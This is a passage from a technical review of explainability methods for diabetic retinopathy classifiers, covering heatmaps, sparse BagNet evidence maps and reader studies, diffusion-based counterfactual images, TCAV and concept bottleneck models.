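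Van Craenendonck, Elen and colleagues (2020) report in *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning* that heatmaps in Google's study could lead readers to see disease in eyes without DR, and that this became less common as readers learned to use the maps. The most plausible explanation is that a heatmap nearly always highlights something, even when there is nothing to find.

Suppose the probability of disease rises from 0.02 for the baseline to 0.05 for a healthy eye, so the contributions add up to only 0.03. If the program scales each map so that its largest value gets the strongest colour, the healthy eye will still have a spot as bright as any in a diseased eye. The colours show the reader where the model found its best evidence for disease, but not that this evidence was negligible. Ayhan and colleagues guarded against this by making the highlighted area also depend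 on the strength of the network's evidence.

The reader may also be mistaken about which output the map explains. If it shows the evidence for "no DR", the coloured areas are what made the eye look healthy. Biswas and colleagues found that their classifier's maps for healthy eyes were usually strongest around the macula and the optic disc. A reader who has just graded several diseased eyes, where the colour marked lesions, could easily look for a lesion in the macula and take a speck of dust or a doubtful red dot for a microaneurysm. That would change the grade to mild, because a single microaneurysm is enough for that grade.

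Hiding the map whenever the model reports no DR would remove this temptation, but it would also remove the highlights from eyes where the model missed the disease. Using the same colour scale for every photograph would probably work better, because weak evidence would then look weak. Google did not test either idea in its three conditions.

### How often the highlights fall on lesions

Google's study measured the readers' answers, which are weak evidence of whether the heatmaps were accurate. Around the same time, other researchers compared heatmaps directly with lesions that experts had outlined.

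Van Craenendonck and colleagues trained three networks to grade DR and drew maps for each with ten methods, including integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. They tested the maps on photographs from IDRiD, an Indian collection in which specialists had outlined the microaneurysms, haemorrhages, hard exudates and soft exudates (cotton wool spots) pixel by pixel. They divided each photograph into 100 squares and found the 15 with the most lesion and the 15 that the map highlighted most. The map's score was the fraction of the 15 lesion squares that it had also highlighted. Squares picked at random would score about 0.15.

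Microaneurysms are so small that they made up only 1% of the outlined pixels. The researchers therefore gave each microaneurysm pixel about 47 times the weight of a haemorrhage pixel. Without this correction, a map could have missed every microaneurysm with almost no effect on its score.

The 30 combinations of network and method scored between 0.21 and 0.51 on 54 photographs. The best, Grad-CAM with the VGG16 network, scored 0.48 on another 27 photographs. So even the best maps missed about half of the squares that mattered most to the experts. In one photograph, the map gave no importance to a large haemorrhage.

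The scores for single lesion types were lower. The best combination reached 0.42 for microaneurysms and 0.29 for soft exudates, with the best scores for haemorrhages and hard exudates in between. The test measured only whether a map picked the right squares, each a tenth of the photograph's width, which may explain why microaneurysms scored highest and why the coarse Grad-CAM did best overall. A blur over a region with several microaneurysms would pass, but it would be little help to a reader looking for one particular dot.

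Ayhan and colleagues used outlines from the same collection but scored the overlap pixel by pixel. Their networks only detected whether an eye had any DR. The maps highlighted small lesions, such as microaneurysms and hard exudates, more strongly than large soft exudates and haemorrhages, though they often covered the small lesions incompletely. They left some very large haemorrhages almost unmarked. On average, the maps matched soft exudates less well than hard ones, although this varied a lot between methods.

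This pattern makes sense for the task because a few microaneurysms are enough to show that an eye has DR, so measuring the big haemorrhage beside them doesn't help the network. The map may therefore accurately show how the network detected DR but omit the haemorrhage, which is what an ophthalmologist most needs to see when grading severity.

Networks with nearly the same accuracy can also produce different maps. Ayhan and colleagues trained five copies of one network, each 84% to 86% accurate on new photographs. On one photograph, the maps from two copies highlighted a soft exudate and the maps from the other three did not. A clinic that updates its software could therefore see different highlights on a photograph even if the grade stays the same.

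A map can match the outlines poorly and still be right. Van Craenendonck and colleagues point out that the networks may have used changes in the vessels, which nobody had outlined. Their test measures only a map's plausibility. To find out whether the model used the highlighted areas, researchers have to alter the image or the model.

### Tests of what the model used

Ayhan and colleagues divided each photograph into 64 patches and replaced them with random noise, four at a time, starting with the patches ranked highest in the heatmap. If the heatmap is faithful, the network's output should fall quickly. They also ranked the patches by the experts' outlines, and compared these rankings with a random order.

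The table's middle column shows how much worse each method matched the outlines than Guided Backprop, which matched them best of the 14. The last column shows how much further the output fell when the researchers replaced 40 patches in the method's order than when they replaced 40 in random order.

| Ranking of the patches | Extra mismatch with the outlines | Extra fall in output |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backprop | 0.00 | 0.50 |
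| SmoothGrad | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| DeConvNet | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Experts' outlines | – | 0.44 |

Covering the lesions that experts had outlined lowered the networks' output about as fast as covering the areas that the better heatmaps highlighted. This is good evidence that the networks relied on the lesions, or at least on the parts of the retina that contained them.

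SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many copies of the photograph, each with random noise added. Its maps often emphasised the blood vessels. They matched the experts' outlines about as well as Guided Backprop's maps did, but covering the areas they highlighted had only a small effect on the network. Agreement with the outlines would have given an ophthalmologist almost no reason to prefer either method, although the network depended far more on the areas highlighted by Guided Backprop.

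In this test, the output may fall because a photograph with squares of noise is unlike anything in the training data, not because a lesion has been removed. Hooker and colleagues dealt with this by removing the highlighted pixels and retraining the network on the altered images. Van Craenendonck and colleagues report that in Hooker's test, which used everyday photographs, most heatmap methods did no better than choosing pixels at random. They add that this result may not carry over to retinal photographs, where their own maps did better than chance at finding lesions.

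In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues altered the model instead. They replaced trained networks' adjustable numbers with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the heatmap after each step. This progressively erased what the networks had learned, so a heatmap that reflects that learning should change. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did, but those from Guided Backprop hardly changed until the random numbers reached the early layers.

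Guided Backprop performed best overall in the comparison by Ayhan and colleagues. Like the plain gradient, it works backwards from the output, but it discards negative values on the way, which gives a much sharper picture. Ayhan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite a likely explanation from other researchers, that the method depends mostly on local patterns in the image and very little on the final layers, where the network assigns a label.

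The two results are compatible. Microaneurysms and small exudates are spots that stand out from their surroundings, so a method that picks out sharp local detail will find many of them whatever the final layers do. The network also relies on these spots, so covering them lowers its output. The map can therefore highlight the right places without showing how the network weighed them, and it may look much the same for "mild" as for "severe". That might be enough for a reader who wants to know where to look, but it doesn't help explain why the model gave one grade rather than another.

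Passing the randomisation test shows only that a map depends on the network's training, not that the map is faithful. Integrated gradients needs particular care because it multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. Parts of the photograph, such as the outline of the disc, can therefore appear in the map even if the network has learned nothing about them. Class evidence maps avoid doubt about the link between map and output because the model computes its output from the map itself.

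### What a more recent classifier highlights

These tests, from 2018 to 2021, did not settle whether a classifier that assigns all five grades follows the written criteria for them. To examine this, Biswas and colleagues in 2025 trained a network on about 35,000 photographs from the American screening service EyePACS. They then made heatmaps for photographs from the Indian collection with Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, and reviewed them by hand.

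The maps usually included relevant signs. Grad-CAM highlighted exudates in 21 of the 32 eyes with moderate DR, and integrated gradients did so in 23. Both methods highlighted haemorrhages in 12 of 13 eyes with proliferative DR. But the maps also prominently highlighted the optic disc, the macula and sometimes the vessels, and the researchers concluded that the network did not consistently follow the international criteria.

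A heatmap can highlight a real lesion even when the grade is wrong. Of the five eyes with mild DR, Grad-CAM marked microaneurysms in four and integrated gradients did so in three, but the network graded all five wrongly. A reader who saw a real microaneurysm highlighted might take this as confirmation of the grade. The network's maps also marked new vessels in eight proliferative eyes, but it graded only half of those eyes correctly.

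The heatmaps also showed a problem that the grades alone would not have shown. Most of the Indian photographs had spots in the same places, which looked like dust or smudges on the camera lens, and the heatmaps highlighted some of them. Biswas and colleagues think the spots may have confused the network. Knowing this, a developer could clean the camera or add dusty images to the training data.

The network was only 49.5% accurate on this collection, so its behavior may not be typical of commercial screening systems. The check for relevant signs was also lenient. If a photograph contained several lesions of one type, the researchers only required the map to highlight one of them. When they automated the comparison, they again counted any overlap, because the overlap was tiny. In one example, the highlighted area and the lesions shared about 2% of their combined area, and in another about 0.5%.

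None of the outlines in these comparisons covered venous beading or IRMA, two of the three criteria for severe DR, so the studies cannot show whether a classifier that grades an eye as severe has detected either sign. It might have inferred the grade from the general amount of haemorrhage and exudate. Exudates do not distinguish severe DR from moderate, so a heatmap that highlights many of them would not support a severe grade, though it would look reassuring.

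Biswas and colleagues could not tell from the heatmaps why the network made its mistakes. The signs of diabetes influenced its wrong answers in much the same way as its right ones. An ophthalmologist deciding whether to overrule a grade can use such a map to find a lesion worth checking, but the map gives little indication that the grade is wrong.

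## Boxes around suspicious patches: the 2025 Tübingen reader study

Researchers at the University of Tübingen built a classifier that computes its answer from a class evidence map, instead of explaining the answer afterwards with a heatmap as Google did. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) drew boxes around the strongest points on this map and tested whether the boxes helped six ophthalmologists. The AI's prediction made the readers more accurate. Adding the boxes made the readers faster, but improved accuracy only slightly more, and that gain may have been due to chance.

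### How the sparse BagNet reaches its answer

The classifier, a sparse BagNet, divides each photograph of 512 by 512 pixels into overlapping patches of 33 by 33 pixels, with a new patch starting every 8 pixels. That makes about 60 patches along each side, or roughly 3,600 in all. The network computes one score for DR and another for a healthy eye for each patch, using only the pixels inside it. The scores for each class, arranged by patch position, form its class evidence map. The program averages each map and converts the averages into probabilities.

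Suppose a photograph had only 100 patches, of which 96 scored zero for DR and the other four scored 90, 60, 30 and 20. The average DR score would be 2.0. If the average score for "healthy" were zero, the probability of DR would be 0.88. The strongest patch would contribute 0.9 of the 2.0, and setting its score to zero would lower the probability to 0.75. These contributions are the numbers that the program added up, so nobody has to estimate them.

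The design goes back to Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading*. They started from a network that averaged about 2,000 learned features over the whole photograph and then weighted the averages to get a score for each class. Both steps are sums, so swapping them leaves the result unchanged:

Σ_d w_dc × (1/N²) Σ_ij F_d,ij = (1/N²) Σ_ij A_c,ij, where A_c,ij = Σ_d w_dc × F_d,ij

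F_d,ij is the strength of feature d at position ij, w_dc is the weight of that feature for class c, and N² is the number of positions. A_c,ij is the evidence for class c at position ij. The swap is useful in a BagNet because each position in the final grid depends on one small patch of the photograph. It would be of little use in an ordinary network, where each position depends on a large part of the photograph.

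The word "sparse" refers to a penalty in the training:

Loss = CE(y, p) + λ Σ_ijc |A_c,ij|

The first term, the cross-entropy, measures how far the predicted probabilities p are from the correct label y. The second is a penalty that adds up the sizes of all the scores, ignoring their signs, and λ sets its strength. Training therefore pushes a score towards zero unless it lowers the cross-entropy by more than it adds to the penalty. Without the penalty, the maps had positive and negative scores all over the retina. On 15 photographs in which an ophthalmologist had marked the lesions, the share of positive patches that contained a lesion rose from 22% without the penalty to 79% with it.

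The penalty made the model slightly less sensitive. In the 2023 tests, it detected 75.0% of eyes with moderate or worse DR, compared with 77.9% for the same design without the penalty and 81.0% for ResNet-50, an ordinary network.

### What the map does not explain

The map is linked exactly to the model's output, but it does not show what within a patch produced the score. A deep network computes each patch's score from 1,089 pixels, and it could have responded to a microaneurysm, a small haemorrhage or a speck of dust. The model does not name signs because its training labels recorded only whether an eye had DR. The ophthalmologist has to look inside the box and decide what is there, whereas some other models name the signs in their output.

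Averaging also discards the arrangement of the patches. If every haemorrhage scored the same, an eye with 84 haemorrhages in one quadrant would get the same average as an eye with 21 in each of the four, but only the second eye meets the haemorrhage criterion for severe DR. A patch may also be too small to show venous beading.

When Djoumessi and colleagues trained the 2023 version to assign all five grades, it misgraded every eye with severe DR, classifying about 95% of them as moderate. They think this happened because the design does not suit the larger lesions in advanced disease. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025) adds a component that combines information from distant parts of the photograph, and the resulting model graded a severe example correctly. But a high score at one spot may then depend on pixels elsewhere.

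The 2025 model had the easier task of detecting any DR, including mild cases. Its accuracy on the internal test photographs was 90.6%, against 91.4% for ResNet-50, which Djoumessi and colleagues call comparable. The two models differed more in sensitivity. Out of 1,000 eyes with DR, the sparse BagNet would detect 709 and ResNet-50 765.

### How often a box contains a lesion

Three ophthalmologists marked the lesions in 65 photographs, 20 with mild and 45 with moderate DR. The researchers combined the marks and calculated localisation precision, the share of highlighted boxes that contained a marked lesion. They also used five other collections that already had outlines. For ResNet-50, they made boxes in the same way from its Guided Backprop heatmaps.

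| Collection | Sparse BagNet | Guided Backprop on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| EyePACS, United States (internal) | 94.1% | 65.6% |
| DDR, China | 96.5% | 24.9% |
| DIARETDB1, Finland | 88.1% | 0.0% |
| FGA-DR, United Arab Emirates | 87.2% | 33.6% |
| IDRiD, India | 80.4% | 14.0% |
| E-Ophtha, France | 65.6% | 3.0% |

The paper's text gives 96.0% for the internal photographs, slightly higher than the figure in its table. Boxes from integrated gradients were much less precise than those from the sparse BagNet. The figure for E-Ophtha is probably low because its outlines cover only microaneurysms and exudates, so a box around a real haemorrhage would count as a mistake.

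The advantage over heatmaps is large, though the comparison changes both the network and the method. Guided Backprop's score of exactly zero on photographs full of lesions is also odd, since the method did well in the earlier comparison by Ayhan and colleagues. But *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) also found only limited overlap between heatmaps and experts' outlines of lesions when it tested Grad-CAM and a related method, HiResCAM, on a newer kind of classifier.

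The sparse BagNet's precision fell to 78.3% for mild disease, compared with 97.0% for moderate. This means about 22 boxes in 100 were empty for mild eyes and 3 in 100 for moderate ones, a large difference in errors, although Djoumessi and colleagues describe the differences as minor. A mild eye may have only one or two microaneurysms, so there are fewer lesions for a box to land on, and mild eyes are also the ones readers most need help with.

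Missed lesions don't affect precision. In the invented photograph from the first section, one box around one haemorrhage would score 100%, even though it left out seven other haemorrhages, five microaneurysms, the exudates and the cotton wool spot. The researchers did not measure the share of lesions found. They had not trained the model to detect lesions, and they argue that a reader doesn't need every lesion to make a diagnosis. This is reasonable for deciding whether an eye has any DR, but not for grading severity, which can depend on the number of lesions or on a single patch of IRMA.

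*TWLR* (2025) describes a system meant to find all the lesions. It grades the photograph, locates lesions and paints over them, then repeats these steps on the edited photograph until the classifier grades the retina as healthy. A lesion that doesn't affect the classifier's grade could still be missed.

### Six ophthalmologists and 60 photographs per task

The readers had between 4 and 17 years of experience. Three of the six were authors of the paper, the same three who had marked the lesions. In each of three tasks, the readers judged whether each of 60 photographs showed DR, and they were told to count even mild disease. In the first task they had no help. In the second they saw the model's prediction and its confidence, and in the third they also saw up to 12 boxes around the patches with the strongest evidence. The researchers warned the readers that some boxes might contain healthy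 retina.

Each set had 20 healthy eyes, 20 with mild DR and 20 with moderate DR. Within each group, the researchers chose 15 photographs that the model had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified. This fixed the model's accuracy at 75%, well below its usual level.

The table shows the share of correct answers. The paper's text gives no percentages for moderate DR, but they follow from the other rows.

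| Photographs | No help | Prediction | Prediction and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Healthy | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Mild DR | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Moderate DR | 78% | 82% | 81% |

Six readers each assessed 60 photographs, giving 360 answers per task. They got 220 right without help, 273 with the AI's prediction, and 283 with both the prediction and the boxes. Most of the improvement came from the prediction, as in Google's study. Adding the boxes led to 14 more correct answers for eyes with mild disease, but three fewer for healthy eyes and one fewer for eyes with moderate disease.

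This was a hard set of photographs. Two thirds of the eyes had DR, so a reader who answered "DR" every time would have scored 66.7%, more than the ophthalmologists scored without help. A reader who always copied the model would have scored 75%, almost the same as the ophthalmologists scored when they could see its prediction.

Across all photographs, readers did significantly better with the prediction than with no help (p = 0.0001). Either form of help was significantly better than none for healthy eyes, but neither was for eyes with moderate disease.

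For eyes with mild disease, adding boxes to the prediction brought a gain of almost 12 points over the prediction alone, but the gain was not significant (p = 0.13). The prediction with boxes was significantly better than no help (p = 0.0003), and the prediction alone was not (p = 0.096). Those two results don't show that the boxes helped, because neither compares the prediction with boxes to the prediction without them. The boxes may well help with mild disease, but the study could not establish it with 120 answers per task from only six people.

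Djoumessi and colleagues report a significant gain from the boxes on photographs that the model had classified correctly (p < 0.0001). But the boxes added only ten correct answers overall and made almost no difference when the model was wrong, so they must have added about ten among the 270 answers where the model was right. That gain seems far too small for such a low p-value.

The evidence on speed is stronger. Readers took an average of 15.2 seconds per photograph without help, 15.9 with the prediction and 11.7 with the boxes. They were significantly faster with the boxes than without help or with the prediction alone (p < 0.0001 for both). Compared with the prediction alone, the boxes cut reading time by about five seconds for healthy eyes and for eyes with mild disease, but the 1.6-second reduction for eyes with moderate disease was not significant.

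Practice is a possible explanation if the readers did the tasks in the order the paper lists them, but it does not fit the times very well, since it should also have made the second task faster than the first. A simpler explanation is that a reader with boxes can go straight to a dozen small squares with the magnifier and spend less time searching the rest of the retina. The risk is that the reader pays less attention to signs outside the boxes. Any such loss was too small to lower overall accuracy here, but the photographs contained no severe or proliferative disease, where a missed sign matters most. The readers' confidence did not rise with either form of help.

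The study also does not show whether it mattered to readers that the boxes came from the model's own computation, because no group saw randomly placed boxes or boxes from a separate lesion detector.

### Did wrong predictions do no harm?

Djoumessi and colleagues write that, unlike in earlier studies, the model's errors did not worsen the ophthalmologists' decisions. They found no significant difference between the three tasks on the photographs the model got wrong. This result is weaker than their claim, because a small study can easily miss a real effect.

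Each task included 15 such photographs, giving 90 answers per task. If readers were right about half the time, accuracy would have to differ between two tasks by roughly 15 percentage points to be statistically significant, and by slightly more after correction for several comparisons. Wrong predictions could therefore have lowered readers' accuracy by ten points without producing a significant difference. The researchers state that they made no formal power calculation, which would have estimated beforehand how many readers and photographs they needed to detect harm of a given size.

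The 15 photographs also mix two kinds of error. In five, the model reported DR in an eye labelled healthy, and in the other ten it missed the disease. A wrong "no DR" might lead a reader to stop looking. Boxes on a healthy eye might persuade a reader that it has DR, as the heatmaps in Google's study seem to have done, but with only 30 answers per task for the healthy eyes, the study has little power to detect this effect.

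The model may have been right in some of the cases counted as errors. In a separate check, two clinicians looked at 30 photographs that were labeled healthy but that the model had confidently classified as DR. The boxes typically contained abnormalities such as microaneurysms or exudates. The clinicians considered these too few or too slight for a diagnosis, although microaneurysms alone count as mild DR. If some labels in the reader study were wrong in the same way, the study would have credited readers with resisting a false prediction when they had rejected a correct one.

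The result is still mildly encouraging, because the study found no sign of large harm even though the model was wrong a quarter of the time. But the readers were experienced, half of them had helped to develop or evaluate the model, and all had heard that boxes could be misleading. Trainees without that warning might respond differently.

### Counterfactual images

The Tübingen group has also made counterfactual images, in which a healthy retina gains lesions until the classifier labels it as having DR, or a diseased retina loses them until the classifier labels it healthy.

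Boreiko, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2022), in *Visual explanations for the detection of diabetic retinopathy from retinal fundus images*, used only the classifier to make the edits. Their program alters the pixels to raise the probability of the chosen class as far as possible within a fixed limit on the total change. This tends to fail with an ordinary classifier, because changes too faint to see can reverse its answer. When the researchers searched for such changes, the classifier kept its correct answer on only 15.2% of the test photographs. A second classifier, trained to resist these changes, kept its correct answer on 66.6%, but its accuracy on unaltered photographs was 78.4%, compared with 89.5% for the first. Averaging the two classifiers' probabilities restored the accuracy and still produced visible, meaningful edits.

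Those edits often looked artificial. To make a diseased retina appear healthy, the program tended to cover the lesions with false blood vessels.

In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) added a diffusion model to make the images realistic. During training, a program adds noise to retinal photographs in 1,000 steps until nothing of the picture is left, and the model learns to reverse each step. It can then start from pure noise and generate images of retinas that never existed.

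To make a counterfactual, the program adds noise to a real photograph but stops halfway, so that the result stays closer to the original. It then removes the noise step by step, and at each step it shifts the image slightly. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models*, give the direction of the shift as

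Γ = λ_c × g_c/‖g_c‖ − λ_d × g_d/‖g_d‖

Here g_c is the direction that raises the probability of the chosen class, and g_d is the direction that takes the image further from the original. The program divides each by its length, so the weights λ_c and λ_d set the balance between them. The diffusion model keeps the image looking like a retina. For g_c, the program takes the direction from the resistant classifier and keeps it within 30 degrees of the direction from the ordinary classifier, which is more accurate.

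If λ_d is high, the image stays close to the original, but the edit may be too small to change the classifier's answer. At 0.7, the classifier still did not classify 27% of the edited diseased photographs as healthy. At 0.3, this figure fell to 6%. At 0.2, the lesions usually vanished, but the program also altered the blood vessels. The researchers chose 0.5, where the figure was 14%, and acknowledge that they judged this by eye.

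### How clinicians judged the edited photographs

In the first test, six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers saw three photographs at a time, two real and one edited, and had to find the edited one. Guessing would succeed 33% of the time. They found 36.3% of the images made with the diffusion model, while the ophthalmologists found 90.4% of those made with the older method. Images edited to look healthy were easier to spot than those edited to look diseased, possibly because the program smoothed the retina or left traces of lesions.

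In the second test, five ophthalmologists judged whether 20 real and 20 edited photographs showed referable DR, to check whether the edits were clinically meaningful. They were right on 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the edited ones, where the right answer for an edited image was the class the program had aimed for. The difference was not significant (p = 0.6), but the test was too small to show that the two kinds of image are equally readable. Ilanchezian and colleagues also chose edited images that more than five people in the first test had taken for real, so the figures describe the method's best results.

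When used to depict severe or proliferative DR, the method usually added only a few scattered haemorrhages, and the classifier gave these images a probability below 0.25 for the intended grade. The researchers attribute this to the small number of advanced cases in the training data. Results were also less convincing for optical coherence tomography (OCT), which shows the layers of the retina in cross-section. Ophthalmologists picked out the edited scans more often than chance. In scans edited to look healthy, the program filled in the cavities left by disease but did not restore the retina's normal thickness.

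### What a counterfactual can establish

A successful counterfactual shows that a particular set of changes was enough to alter the classifier's answer, which anyone can check by running the classifier on the edited image. In one example, the program changed an eye from moderate to mild by removing the exudates and adding a single microaneurysm, which agrees with the written scale. This suggests that the classifier had learned something close to the distinction that doctors make. A box marks a place without showing how its contents affect the answer.

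Some of the changes may not have been necessary. If the program erased eight haemorrhages and a cotton wool spot, erasing the haemorrhages alone might have been enough. The classifier may also have used lesions that the program left in the image. In this study it counted mild DR as healthy, so the program could stop while small lesions were still visible.

The diffusion model adds uncertainty because it has learned from thousands of photographs what retinal lesions look like, and so may turn the classifier's vague push towards darker pixels into a perfect haemorrhage. Boreiko and colleagues had warned that another kind of image generator could hide undesirable behaviour by the classifier in this way, and they saw the lack of a generator as an advantage of their own method. The false vessels in their images looked wrong to doctors, but they came from the classifier alone. The more realistic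 images are easier to believe but may be less faithful to the classifier. This matters for one use that Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest, checking whether a classifier relies on hospital logos or other irrelevant marks.

They also suggest showing patients how their own retina might look with good or poor blood sugar control. Such a picture could be persuasive, but it is not a forecast, because the model learned from separate photographs with disease labels rather than from patients followed over time. The position of an added haemorrhage therefore does not predict where a real one will appear.

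Neither test measured whether counterfactual images help anyone diagnose a new patient. Each image took just over a minute to generate, while the readers in the box study needed about 12 seconds for the whole decision.

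## Models that name the signs before the diagnosis

The boxes in the Tübingen study marked places on the retina, and the ophthalmologists had to work out what was inside them. Other models name what they find, such as a microaneurysm or a hard exudate. Machine learning researchers use the word "concept" for a category that people can understand. For DR, the obvious concepts are the signs in the grading scale.

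In *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, Storås and Sundgaard (2024) compared two ways of explaining a DR grade by named signs. One method measures how an ordinary trained classifier responds to each sign. The other uses a model that first predicts the signs and then computes the grade from those predictions. The ordinary classifier graded a mixed set of photographs much better, but only the second model let a user correct a predicted sign and see the grade change.

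### Testing a trained classifier for a sign

The method for trained classifiers is testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. Partway through its computation, a network has turned the photograph into a long list of numbers, and these numbers tend to differ between photographs with haemorrhages and photographs without them. A researcher runs examples of both kinds through the network and fits the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of numbers. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the photographs with haemorrhages.

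The program then takes another photograph and calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for a particular grade. This is a directional derivative:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the list of numbers for photograph x, h is the part of the network that turns those numbers into a score for the grade, and v is the concept activation vector. The TCAV score is the share of photographs with that grade for which S(x) is above zero.

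Suppose the list has only two numbers and the vector for haemorrhages is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one severe eye is (0.5, 0.25), S is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so more "haemorrhage" would raise the score for severe DR. If the gradient for another severe eye is (−1.0, 0.5), S is −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2, so more "haemorrhage" would lower the score. If S is positive for 40 out of 50 severe eyes, the TCAV score is 40/50 = 0.8.

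The score measures how often a sign pushes towards a grade, but not how strongly. A sign that made a tiny difference in all 50 eyes would score 1.0, higher than a sign that made a large difference in 40. The score also describes a group of photographs, so it is more useful to a developer than to an ophthalmologist grading a single eye.

One of Kim and colleagues' examples was a DR classifier that often graded mild DR as moderate. TCAV showed that the classifier linked mild DR with haemorrhages that belong to a higher grade. A heatmap might have highlighted the same haemorrhages, but it would not have shown that they were the problem.

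Storås and Sundgaard tested six signs: microaneurysms, haemorrhages, hard exudates, soft exudates (cotton wool spots), IRMA and new vessels. For each sign, they used 45 photographs with it and 45 without it, and repeated the test with 20 different sets of photographs without the sign to rule out chance results. They then calculated scores on 50 photographs of each grade.

Most of the results agreed with the international scale. Microaneurysms were the most important sign for mild DR, and new vessels ranked highest for proliferative DR. Unexpectedly, IRMA ranked highest for moderate DR, although an eye with prominent IRMA should be graded severe. The researchers found that several photographs labelled moderate did contain IRMA. The graders may have made mistakes, or the IRMA may have been too slight to count as prominent. Storås and Sundgaard think the link between IRMA and moderate DR partly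 explains why the classifier also graded several severe eyes as moderate.

A direction may capture more than the sign it is named after. The researchers balanced the presence of other signs between the two sets of examples, but not their number, and eyes with IRMA may well have more haemorrhages too. All 81 photographs from one Indian collection contained microaneurysms, so none of them could serve as an example without microaneurysms. The direction for microaneurysms might therefore partly reflect differences between that clinic's camera and the others. Cropping the examples to the area around the sign made no significant difference, but the crops had a minimum size, so cropping removed very little from the smaller photographs.

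### From photograph to signs to grade

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. The network ends in a narrow layer with one score for each sign, and a second, simple model computes the diagnosis from those scores alone. The scores therefore fully determine the diagnosis, just as a class evidence map determines its output.

A model can name signs without basing its diagnosis on them. *TWLR*, for example, matches the photograph to short descriptions such as "small red dots" to predict the grade and four types of lesion side by side, so its grade does not have to follow from the lesions it lists.

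Storås and Sundgaard trained their bottleneck model in two steps. First, they took a network they had trained to grade DR and retrained it to predict whether each of the six signs was present. Then they fitted a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the sign scores for each grade and converts the sums into probabilities.

The training photographs needed a grade and labels for all six signs, and only one public collection, FGADR, with 1,842 photographs, had both. The researchers also trained a version with only the four most common signs, leaving out IRMA and new vessels, which let them add photographs from three other collections.

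On test photographs from FGADR, the six-sign model judged 86.2% of the signs correctly and the four-sign model 82.5%. The six-sign model probably scored higher partly because some cases were easy. Only 49 of the 1,842 photographs show new vessels, so a model that never reported them would be right about that sign roughly 97% of the time. The four-sign model did better on the four common signs. If mistakes were independent, a model that judged 86.2% of signs correctly would get all six right for only 41% of photographs. The true share may be higher because mistakes tend to cluster in poor photographs, but clinicians can still expect many of the lists to contain an error.

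The table compares the grading. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for each of the five grades, so rare grades count as much as common ones. The mixed test set combines photographs from FGADR and three other collections.

| Model | Mixed set, accuracy | Mixed set, balanced | FGADR, accuracy | FGADR, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 81.2% | 62.3% | 66.7% | 55.2% |
| Four-sign bottleneck | 71.9% | 44.8% | 52.9% | 51.7% |
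| Six-sign bottleneck | 24.8% | 39.9% | 55.0% | 56.0% |

On the mixed set, the six-sign model was right far less often than a program that always answered "no DR" would have been, since about 68% of the photographs in those collections show no DR. Only about 5% of FGADR's photographs are of healthy eyes, and although the researchers added some photographs of healthy eyes to the training data, the model may still have learned to find signs almost everywhere. On FGADR itself, its accuracy was nearly 12 points lower than the ordinary classifier's, but it matched the classifier on balanced accuracy.

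Storås and Sundgaard conclude that TCAV is the better compromise until larger annotated collections exist. Their results do not show that a bottleneck itself makes grading worse, because the ordinary classifier was also trained on many more graded photographs.

### Correcting a sign by hand

The main attraction of a bottleneck model is that a clinician can change a sign score and the model will recompute the grade. Suppose a model gives the invented photograph from the first section a score of 0.90 for haemorrhages and 0.10 for IRMA, and the choice is between moderate and severe. The logistic regression might compute the evidence for severe as

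−2.5 + 4 × IRMA + 0.5 × haemorrhages

This comes to −1.65, which corresponds to a probability of 0.16, so the model's grade is "moderate". An ophthalmologist judges that the tangle of vessels in the nasal quadrant is IRMA and raises the IRMA score to 0.95. The evidence is now 1.75, the probability is 0.85, and the grade changes to "severe".

Similarly, the model in the study graded an eye with proliferative disease as only severe because it had missed the new vessels. It gave the right grade once the researchers corrected that sign.

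No clinicians took part in these tests. The researchers instead used the collection's annotations to find the signs the model had got wrong. They replaced the score of a missed sign with the 99th percentile of that sign's scores in the training photographs, and the score of a sign reported in error with the 1st percentile.

When the researchers corrected the wrong signs only in photographs that the model had misgraded, balanced accuracy rose from 56.0% to 69.4%, and plain accuracy from 55.0% to 64.6%. But choosing those photographs requires someone who already knows which grades are wrong, and that person doesn't need the model's grade. When the researchers corrected the wrong signs in every test photograph, balanced accuracy rose only to 59.0% and plain accuracy fell to 54.0%.

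These figures are a problem for the method. Out of 100 photographs, the model graded 55 correctly. Correcting the signs fixed about ten of the 45 wrong grades, but the number of correct grades did not rise, so the corrections must also have spoiled about ten of the 55. In those cases the model had reached the right grade from a wrong list of signs, and an ophthalmologist who corrected the list would have received a wrong grade.

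It is also unclear how much an ophthalmologist gains by correcting a sign instead of the grade. An ophthalmologist who sees new vessels knows the disease is proliferative and can write that down directly. Correcting the sign does record where the clinician and the model disagreed, which would help a developer find repeated mistakes. Storås and Sundgaard say the next step is to get feedback from ophthalmologists.

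### Sign scores that carry other information

One possible reason for the spoiled grades is concept leakage, which happens when the score for a sign carries information beyond whether the sign is present. The training labels record only whether a haemorrhage is present, but the network outputs a decimal score, which may be higher for an eye with 60 haemorrhages than for an eye with one. The grading model can use that difference. A clinician who sees scores of 0.81 and 0.97 for two eyes would probably read them as levels of confidence that a haemorrhage is present.

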